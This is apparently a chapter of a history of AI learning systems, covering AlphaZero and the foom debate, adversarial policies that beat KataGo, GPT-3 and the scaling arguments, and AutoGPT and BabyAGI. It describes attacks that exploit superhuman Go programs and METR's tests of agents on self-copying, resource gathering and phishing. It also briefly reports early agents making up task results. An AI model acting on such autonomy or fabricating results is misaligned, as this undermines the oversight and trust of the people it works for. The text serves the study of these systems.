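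Romstad also suggested that volunteers might build a similar program by pooling their computers. Leela Chess Zero, a project of this kind, began in January 2018 and was soon about as strong as Stockfish. Stockfish pulled ahead again after its developers added a small neural network to its conventional search. Larry Kaufman, who worked on a rival chess program, had predicted that the strongest program would probably be such a hybrid.

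### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what Go showed

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought it could not, because he expected ability in each field to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts made by many companies, so no single group could get very far ahead.

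AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict this. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that the program used none of the knowledge about Go that humans had built up over centuries, yet was stronger than its predecessors. It was also simpler, and one laboratory had built it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky had expected the fastest gains to come from AI that improves itself, but these gains came without any self-improvement.

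He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He also admitted he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted it was anywhere near the last one that general AI would need. In his experience, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He had estimated that at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

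Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about what AlphaGo Zero could do, but disagreed about whether broad ability requires a complicated system. One program that plays one game could not settle that, but it was some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because human knowledge had seemed essential to Go and turned out not to be. Hanson gave this too little weight when he treated the program as just another tool.

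One reader who leaned towards Hanson said a useful test would be whether AI systems kept gaining abilities over the long run without becoming more complex. Daniel Kokotajlo, rereading Yudkowsky's post some years later, thought much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design and a lot of computation beat more specialised programs. Hanson had not changed his mind by September 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk.

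### How much DeepMind built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointing out that the programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board, and had chosen a convolutional network. He thought DQN was closer to a blank slate, since it had no tree search and nobody had given it the rules. In his view, the programs succeeded because DeepMind had built in the right things, so they were evidence against learning everything from experience.

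This was a fair description of the program, and DeepMind's paper listed most of the same ingredients. Marcus and DeepMind differed mainly over what counts as knowledge. The rules of chess specify which moves are legal but not which are good, and AlphaZero learned that part by itself.

Marcus also warned against assuming that the method would work on everything. He thought it might well master other games in which two players take turns and nothing is hidden or left to chance, but poker has hidden cards, and the board game Diplomacy depends on forming alliances. He repeated Lake and colleagues' objection to DQN, that the program might have to train again for a new goal, and added that even a different board size might require this.

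Some other descriptions were less careful. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, said that AlphaZero could approach perfect play in any two-player strategy game, given the rules and enough hardware, although DeepMind had tested it on three games. In the headline of its 2017 article *AlphaGo Zero*, the website KDnuggets called that system the most significant research advance in AI. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote, more narrowly, that reinforcement learning systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise", which was clearly true of Go. Axios quoted him in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

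For *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, Axios asked nine people in the field to name the year's most important story. Only Geoffrey Hinton mentioned AlphaZero, as one of three impressive advances, and he thought nothing in 2017 was as spectacular as AlphaGo had been in 2016. Andrew Ng and Andrew Moore both chose Libratus, a program that had beaten four professional poker players, and Ng said it had taken much more innovation than AlphaGo. Others chose ethics, medicine or, in Rodney Brooks's case, a television advertisement for American football that used machine learning as a selling point. The answers give no sign of general excitement about AlphaZero, but the sample was small, AlphaZero was only weeks old, and a "story" need not be a technical advance.

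### What the method needed

AlphaZero could learn so much in nine hours because chess is unusually convenient for a computer. The program could calculate exactly what position would follow any move, so its simulations were always accurate. It could also play games very quickly, completing 44 million during its chess training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Each game ended with a definite result under the rules, so the network always had something to learn from.

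Most work is not like this. A company negotiating a contract can't accurately simulate the other side or replay the negotiation a million times, and it may not know for years whether it got a good deal. Hidden information is also a problem. In poker, the value of a hand depends on the opponent's cards and on what each player believes about the other, so a search that assigns one value to each visible position is not enough.

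DeepMind removed one of these requirements in 2019 with MuZero, which does not use the rules when it searches. Its network turns the current position into a set of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers change after each action. It uses them to estimate the reward, the value of the position and the best moves. MC-AIXI had also planned with a learned model, but it had to predict every bit of the next observation. MuZero predicts only what it needs to choose an action, so it can ignore details such as the colour of the background.

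MuZero matched or exceeded AlphaZero's play in Go, chess and shogi, and also learned Atari games. Unlike AlphaZero, it did not have to be told in advance what its actions would do, but it still needed a working copy of each game to practise in, a score or result to learn from, and a list of the actions available at each turn.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. Its moves are steps in a proof, and it has no opponent. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a finished proof is as definite a result as checkmate. AlphaProof trained on about a million mathematics problems that a language model had translated from ordinary language into Lean.

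AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems by hand, and the program took up to three days on some of them, far longer than contestants get. AI has since proved much harder theorems.

### Speed and generality

Yudkowsky was right that a simple method could overtake human experts very quickly. Two months after his post, AlphaZero added to his evidence by passing the best chess and shogi programs within hours. He was less right about one laboratory pulling far ahead, because volunteers released Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero, a week after DeepMind's paper on that program. KataGo, another open program, later learned Go with far less computation than earlier copies.

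Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was far from the last tool that general AI would need. AlphaZero's descendants stayed in areas where a computer can check the result, and the broadest systems of the 2020s grew out of language models. But those models gained a wide range of abilities from one fairly simple design, which Hanson had doubted was possible. His estimate of centuries now looks far too long. It was reasonable in 2017 to think that Go revealed little about general AI, but much less reasonable to assume that progress would continue at its past rate.

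Marcus was right that success at board games did not mean the same program could do everything. But he also called it indisputable that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. Less than two years later, MuZero did as well without using the rules in its search, though it kept the tree search, which Marcus had considered vital.

DeepMind's claims about generality were fairly careful by 2018. According to VentureBeat (2018), David Silver told reporters that AlphaGo's victory was the start of a journey towards "a general-purpose learning system" and that AlphaZero was the next step. In *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the full results, the team wrote that the method could potentially master any game that has no hidden information, but warned that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

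### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in superhuman Go programs that a beginner could understand. They trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

The attacking program trained by AlphaZero's method, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

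The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. After Wang and colleagues blocked it, training produced a more serious attack. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

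The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. Human experts could also learn its strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

Wang and colleagues did not attack AlphaZero, which DeepMind has never released, but they cite a separate attack on a private copy. That attack won 90% of its games when the copy did not search and 65% when the copy ran 800 simulations per move.

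Many researchers had reason to expect the program to be more reliable. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Reliability also looked easy to achieve in Go, because the program was much stronger than any human and an attacker could only place stones or pass.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already started adding positions with the ring trick to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of the time after further training that used 8% as much computation as the defence. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture.

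They next ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to deal with them. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, then used another version of the ring to beat it in 81% of games at a superhuman setting. The versions look almost the same to a human player and are equally easy to stop, but the program had apparently learned to handle each one separately.

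The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the original design was at fault. The new program reached professional strength but lost to the same trick. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. Pollack and Blair had thought that backgammon's dice helped to prevent this kind of problem. Go has no dice, and the ring trick works so poorly against competent humans that a strong program would be unlikely to play it against itself.

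## GPT-3 (2020): a text predictor that learns tasks from examples

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. It is an odd entry in a list of learning agents because it only predicted text, without taking actions or receiving rewards. But people could give it a new task by typing a few examples, and the same network could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and add numbers. In this respect it was more general than DQN and AlphaZero, which had needed a separate network for each game. Within three years, programmers were running similar models in loops as agents.

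The most detailed argument about GPT-3 was between two pseudonymous bloggers, nostalgebraist and Gwern. Both had spent a lot of time with its predecessor, GPT-2. Both thought GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of it, which disappointed nostalgebraist and alarmed Gwern.

### Learning a task from a prompt

GPT-3 reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given up to 2,048 tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

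In training, the error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69. If it gave "mat" a probability of 0.05, the error is 3.0. Training reduces the average error, which researchers call the loss.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, mostly from web pages. The largest, GPT-3, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many weights, 175 billion in total.

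Now suppose someone gives GPT-3 this prompt:

anteleph = elephant; llaumbre = umbrella; dercylin =

The natural continuation is "cylinder", because each scrambled word is the original with its last three letters moved to the front. The prompt doesn't explain the puzzle, so GPT-3 has to infer the rule from the examples. This is called in-context learning. On puzzles like this, GPT-3 found the right word 4% of the time with only an instruction, 22% with one example and 38% with a hundred.

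GPT-3 learned to pick up tasks from examples, though nobody designed it to. Brown and colleagues suggest that it learned this skill because ordinary text often contains small repeated tasks, such as a list of corrected spellings. A network that detects the pattern partway through the list will predict the rest better.

### The scaling law

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a larger model would be better. Four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. If researchers divide the available computation sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss is

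L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

where C is the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For that much computation, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, the same as that of a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 17%. Ten times as much computation would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, lowering it to 1.57 and raising the equivalent probability to 21%. To reach a loss of 1, OpenAI would need 85,000 times the computation it used for GPT-3.

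The formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict a loss of almost zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the curve must flatten at some point, though they had found no sign of this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a minimum loss to the formula and treats such laws as descriptions of the range that researchers have measured. Brown and colleagues extended that range with GPT-3 and reported little or no departure from the curve over another hundredfold increase in computation.

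Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most extra computation on a larger model. For ten times the computation, their formula gives about five times as many weights but less than twice as much text. This is partly because larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. OpenAI followed this advice, but in 2022 DeepMind's research on its Chinchilla model indicated that GPT-3 and its early rivals should have been trained on much more text.

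The law predicts only the loss. It does not predict at what size a model will learn to add.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests in Brown and colleagues' paper. Most of the earlier systems had been trained specifically for the test in question, often on thousands of examples.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier system |
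|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Answer trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Remove stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Answer hard school science questions (ARC) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| Answer high-school reading questions (RACE) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
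| Spell a reversed word forwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

Examples helped a lot on the first four tasks and hardly at all on the last three. They also helped larger models more. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples made it clear that the answer was a single word, which raised GPT-3's score by ten points but lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty.

Arithmetic improved most abruptly with model size. The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. GPT-3 got all of them right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers. It also made mistakes that people make, such as failing to carry a 1.

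GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task, but none worked well. They suspected that the weakness was partly due to the model reading only from left to right.

Some test questions also appeared in the training text. OpenAI had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. On most tests, the score barely changed when the team counted only the questions that were certainly not in the training text.

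Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 really learns a task from the prompt or only recognises one that it learned in training. They thought the answer probably depended on the task. A page of examples isn't enough to learn French from, so GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it seemed more likely to have learned the word puzzles from the prompt.

### "A disappointing paper"

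Within days, nostalgebraist (2020) published a review called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist, who worked in machine learning and ran a chatbot based on GPT-2, argued that GPT-2 had been important because it showed what happens when a transformer gets much bigger. Other groups had since built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion weights, so nostalgebraist called one with 175 billion "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance".

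The scores did not change nostalgebraist's mind. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test. The best specially trained system scored 89.0, and BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, scored 69.0 after training for the tests. Nostalgebraist thought the first example helped GPT-3 but saw little improvement after that, while Brown and colleagues described the same results as a steady gain.

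Nostalgebraist's best argument was about arithmetic. If GPT-3 had learned to add from its training text, it would need only an example or two to recognize the task as addition, but Brown and colleagues gave it fifty, and it is hard to say what the fiftieth contributes after the other forty-nine. If GPT-3 was instead learning to add from the examples, it would have a general ability to learn formal systems, which would be astonishing in a language model. Nostalgebraist doubted this and later proposed testing it by making up a false arithmetic, in which + means something else, and checking whether GPT-3 learns it about as well as the real one.

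Nostalgebraist was most impressed by an experiment that the paper treated as minor. Brown and colleagues invented words, gave GPT-3 the definitions and asked it to use them in sentences. Told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, it wrote about a little sister who got excited and started doing farduddles. GPT-3 used all five invented words plausibly, but five is too few to measure how well it learns new words. Gary Marcus had focused on this kind of learning when he criticised GPT-2.

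Nostalgebraist also posted the review on LessWrong. In the most popular reply, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that scaling up the same design would bring more general abilities, and that GPT-3 had now confirmed this prediction. Another commenter, dxu, listed eight tests on which smaller models had made little or no progress before a larger one suddenly improved. Dxu argued that flat results from smaller models were therefore weak evidence that a larger one would never learn a task. Nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and thought most of these jumps could be noise.

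They also disagreed about usefulness. Nostalgebraist had found that spending a few days preparing training data for a specific problem worked better than anything else, and expected that people would always prefer this to writing prompts.

### Why Gwern thought the trend was the news

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first written in 2020, Gwern agreed that GPT-3 was simple and called its design obsolete. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start running out before 100 billion weights, but they hadn't, even though OpenAI had done little except make the model bigger. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, a lot for a machine learning experiment but very little for a government or a large company, which could therefore afford much larger models.

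Gwern also had a theory of why better prediction should lead to intelligence. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to encode each one. Learning letter frequencies cuts this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that, what remains is harder to learn and matters less often. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. People reach about 0.7 bits, and to match them a model would have to follow arguments, keep track of who is alive, and learn that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt.

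Gwern had long found this argument logical but unconvincing, and compared it with AIXI, which works only in theory. He thought a model might need more text than exists, or use all its capacity to memorise facts. The LessWrong critic of MC-AIXI had also warned that prediction might be as hard as the whole problem. Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence that prediction was not that hard.

Gwern's essay overstates how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It describes a halving, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, the correction helps Gwern's case, because it means the same gain in abilities came with a smaller drop in loss.

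The essay also refers to a comparison by Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, in which learning without labels is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Gwern thought GPT-3 showed that learning without labels was making progress, but LeCun remained sceptical that scaling up language models would produce general intelligence.

### Would a lower loss make models smarter?

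By 2021 the disagreement had narrowed. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that the loss would keep falling, perhaps indefinitely, and that a perfect text predictor would have most human abilities. Nostalgebraist doubted only that models would get smarter fast enough to matter. If each noticeable improvement took another hundred tenfold increases in computation, the scaling law would be true but irrelevant.

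The post argued that tests with prompts could not settle this, because a larger model might do better either by being more capable at the task or only by being better at guessing which task the person had in mind. Experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, supported the point. When GPT-3 failed to translate a French sentence without examples, it had often repeated the French or started a new line instead of attempting a translation. The examples seemed to indicate the task rather than teach GPT-3 how to translate. In another test, GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task and 50% after ten examples. It reached 76% with no examples when the prompt looked like code documentation.

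These results weaken the paper's claim that GPT-3 learns from examples, as nostalgebraist had suspected. They also suggest that the paper underestimated the model. A commenter on the 2020 review reported that someone had closed half the gap on WiC just by writing a better prompt.

In reply to the 2021 post, janus argued that small improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.003% chance of finishing. That chance rises to 37% if the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 90% if it does so 99.9% of the time. A smooth improvement in the loss could therefore suddenly turn a useless program into a reliable one. Nostalgebraist had not considered this argument and thought it might explain the jump in arithmetic.

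Nostalgebraist still expected little abstract reasoning from larger models. People often reason by producing many ideas, criticising them and discarding most. GPT-3 could not discard anything it had written, so by the time it could detect a mistake, the mistake was already part of the text it had to continue.

### Was disappointment the consensus?

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper had met with "much scoffing" and that disappointment "was the consensus". Gwern had taken a side in the argument, and the essay's success would look more impressive if the consensus had been against it.

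Some evidence supports this account. Gwern had already noted in 2020 that researchers showed remarkably little interest and that OpenAI had not published a blog post. (OpenAI's web page for *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020) carries the paper's date but may have been posted later.) Some language researchers had also rejected scaling up models in advance. Brown and colleagues quote a paper which noted that doubling a model's size had recently added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA and concluded that much more hardware and data "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record on that test by 18 points.

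But nostalgebraist's review received so many downvotes on LessWrong that one reader wrote to defend it, and the most popular comment disagreed with it. This shows only what one forum thought, and its members were unusually interested in general AI. Not all machine learning researchers were disappointed either. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference, chose Brown and colleagues to give a talk in December 2020, and by Gwern's own account the paper won a best paper award.

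Reports from early 2021 were also positive. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called GPT-3's behaviour surprising but noted that it did not beat specially trained models on every test. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came from scale alone. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. People who attend a discussion of GPT-3 are probably more impressed by it than most, and the participants had already seen months of examples from users.

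The first weeks may well have been quiet, with many dismissive comments, but that doesn't mean researchers had reached a consensus. Nostalgebraist later admitted making a similar mistake, which was to treat the claim that large transformers behave like small ones as settled when experts still disagreed.

### How the predictions turned out

Nostalgebraist was wrong that people would always prefer training a model to prompting it. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 soon after the review, which surprised nostalgebraist. Most people now use language models by typing what they want. These models have had extra training to follow instructions, so users often don't need to give examples.

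The forecast about abstract reasoning failed more clearly. Language models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The forecast was about future language models, so it covers these systems, though they are arguably no longer pure text predictors. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning and let them work through a problem at length before answering, so they can abandon a bad idea, which nostalgebraist had said GPT-3 couldn't do. But some of the progress needed no new training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook with later updates, describes how models solve harder problems when the examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps, or when the prompt just includes an instruction to think step by step.

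The forecast was an underreaction. By late 2021 OpenAI had released Codex, a version of GPT-3 that wrote working code, and janus asked whether it had changed nostalgebraist's mind. It had, but only slightly. Nostalgebraist had correctly identified what the models lacked but seems to have assumed that developers would not add it.

Nostalgebraist also predicted that GPT-4 would still contradict itself in stories, but "a little less often" than GPT-3, which had once written a Harry Potter plot in which the headmaster, Dumbledore, dies and later turns up alive. The first part was too easy to pass, since a single contradiction would make it true. "A little" was too pessimistic, because models since then have become much better at keeping a long story consistent.

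In a later comment on the 2020 review, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, because it had been worth finding out what happens at that scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". The criticism of the paper's methods has held up better than the forecasts.

Gwern was right that larger models would keep improving but wrong about how people would respond. In the 2020 essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race, and argued that Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware but did not believe in scaling. By May 2022 both had built very large language models, and Facebook was releasing one to the public. In an essay that year, Gwern predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity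 to let people use such models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its rivals rushed to compete. Gwern has since called this the most important wrong prediction in the 2022 essay. In a 2025 note in the original essay, Gwern answers "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, but attributes the panic mostly to ChatGPT.

The strongest version of Gwern's hypothesis is that sophisticated behaviour will emerge if developers simply keep enlarging the same kind of network. This version is harder to judge because developers have done more than enlarge the networks. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that scaling up pure prediction would probably reach a limit, and suggested learning goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers have since done all three.

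GPT-3 raised one LessWrong commenter's confidence from 60% to 90% that language models would keep scaling, and from about 20% to 30% that some sort of transformative AI was less than five years away. Language models did keep scaling, but the second forecast can't be scored because the commenter didn't define "transformative", and people could still argue in 2025 about whether such AI had arrived.

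## AutoGPT and BabyAGI (2023): language models run in a loop

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are programs that call a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal with little human help. Both came out in spring 2023, within three weeks of OpenAI's GPT-4, and neither contained a new model or learning method. GPT-3 had shown that a text predictor could pick up a task from a prompt. The new programs used the predicted text to choose the next action and then carried it out.

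Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, created BabyAGI. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend suggested the name BabyAGI, which refers to artificial general intelligence. In his notes on the project, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, Nakajima warns that he has never worked as a developer and that the code is "not meant for production use".

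### One task from start to finish

Suppose someone asks AutoGPT to find the cheapest 1.5-litre kettle on sale and save its name and price in a file. The scaffold puts this goal into a prompt, along with a list of commands (search the web, read a page, write a file) and an instruction to answer in a fixed format. GPT-4's answer contains a plan, some criticism of the plan, and one command. GPT-4 can only write text, so the scaffold reads the command and carries it out. It then stores the result, adds it to the next prompt and calls GPT-4 again.

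| Step | Command from GPT-4 | Result that the scaffold stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for 1.5-litre kettles | Links to three shops |
| 2 | Read the first shop's page | Kettle A, £24 |
| 3 | Read the second shop's page | Kettle B, £19 |
| 4 | Write "Kettle B, £19" to a file | File saved |
| 5 | Finish | – |

In this example, the agent left out the third shop. The program cannot detect this, because GPT-4 also decides when the task is finished.

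The standard version of GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for the full history of a long task. Many of these agents therefore kept their results in a vector database, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before each step, the scaffold looked up the stored results closest in meaning to the current task and copied them into the prompt.

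BabyAGI organised its work around a to-do list. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes a cycle of creating, carrying out and prioritising tasks. The same model did each job with a different prompt. The first version had fewer than 150 lines of code and, unlike AutoGPT, no tools. If the next task was to check a price, GPT-4 could only write an answer, which might be a made-up price. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* described the program as one that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Other developers soon built versions that could search the web and run code.

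The earlier game-playing agents improved with practice. TD-Gammon changed its weights after every move, and AlphaZero's network learned from each batch of finished games. GPT-4's weights stayed the same however long AutoGPT ran, so an agent that repeatedly failed at a task would not get better at it unless a useful note about the failures was included in its prompt. AutoGPT also had no reward signal and no simulator. AlphaZero could discard a bad move during its search, but AutoGPT could not take back a bad email after sending it.

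### How mistakes compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. This explains why MC-AIXI's simulations were unreliable and why janus argued that small improvements matter a great deal in long tasks.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
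| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 690 steps |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time looks good in a short demonstration and fails at most long tasks. But cutting its error rate to a fifth lets it handle tasks about five times as long.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never repaired, and neither assumption was quite true of AutoGPT. If an agent fixes half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. But one mistake can also cause others. Once an invented price is in the agent's memory, it appears in later prompts as a fact, and the agent may spend the next ten steps acting on it.

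### The excitement of April 2023

Within a month AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Richards had presented the program as an AI that would develop and run businesses by itself to increase its owner's net worth. People posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, preparing podcasts, and writing and testing software.

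Investors were also interested in agents. Adept and Inflection, two start-ups building commercial AI assistants, had already raised $415 million and $225 million respectively. Kahn suggests that free programs like AutoGPT and BabyAGI could threaten them.

Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay in a newsletter for AI engineers, announced that the next "killer app" after ChatGPT had arrived. It predicted "fleets" of agents working together and platforms for building agents. But it warned that AutoGPT was "very likely to go wrong" if it ran without a person approving each step, and listed invented facts and omissions among the problems with creating tasks. Because planning was a known weakness of GPT-4, the essay expected that reliable agents would probably need better models.

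Some AI safety writers thought the programs would change their field. In a LessWrong post that April, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd argued that such agents could bring general AI closer but might also be easier to oversee, since they state their goals and plans in English. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that agents built on GPT were "potentially much more powerful" than language models alone and could be hard to control, though he thought the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI.

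Running these agents could be expensive. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written. An agent that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 at each step would spend 21 cents per step, or $10.50 on a task of 50 steps, whether or not it succeeded.

Users soon complained about agents that repeated the same search, acted on invented facts or never finished. A video of one success could not show how often agents failed. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, was excited about agents but told Kahn it would matter what they were best suited for and how robust they were once many people tried them on unusual tasks.

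### What the first controlled tests found

Researchers began to answer Benaich's second question within months. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) set 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including an online shop and a forum, and checked whether the agent had achieved the intended result. The best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on 466 questions. Each has a short, definite answer, but finding it may require searching the web, reading files and combining the results. The questions have three levels of difficulty, and the easiest usually take a person no more than about five steps. AutoGPT, running on GPT-4, correctly answered about 14% of the easiest questions, fewer than 1% of the middle group and none of the hardest. GPT-4 without tools scored 9%, 3% and zero. People scored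 92% overall. The loop therefore helped a little on short tasks and, if anything, did harm on longer ones, as one would expect if mistakes compound.

The nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, was more interested in danger than usefulness. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), it gave four agents 12 tasks that might help an AI gather resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to running a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others.

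These scores apply to particular combinations of model and scaffold, and GPT-4 might have scored higher with a better scaffold. However, the three groups used different tasks and agents, and all found that agents in 2023 failed at most longer tasks.

### Why similar loops began to work

Language models became much more reliable at individual steps over the next two years, partly because developers changed the way they trained the models. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *How a big shift in training LLMs led to a capability explosion* (2025), explains the change with an older experiment on a kart-racing video game. Stéphane Ross, a graduate student, trained a neural network to steer by copying his driving. Ross nearly always stayed on the track, so when small errors took the network towards the edge, it had no examples of how to get back. The network did much better after Ross let it drive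 and supplied the right action for each situation it reached.

Training only on text prediction has a similar weakness, because most published text is finished work and contains few examples of someone noticing a mistake halfway through and trying something else. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own attempts, including the ones that start badly.

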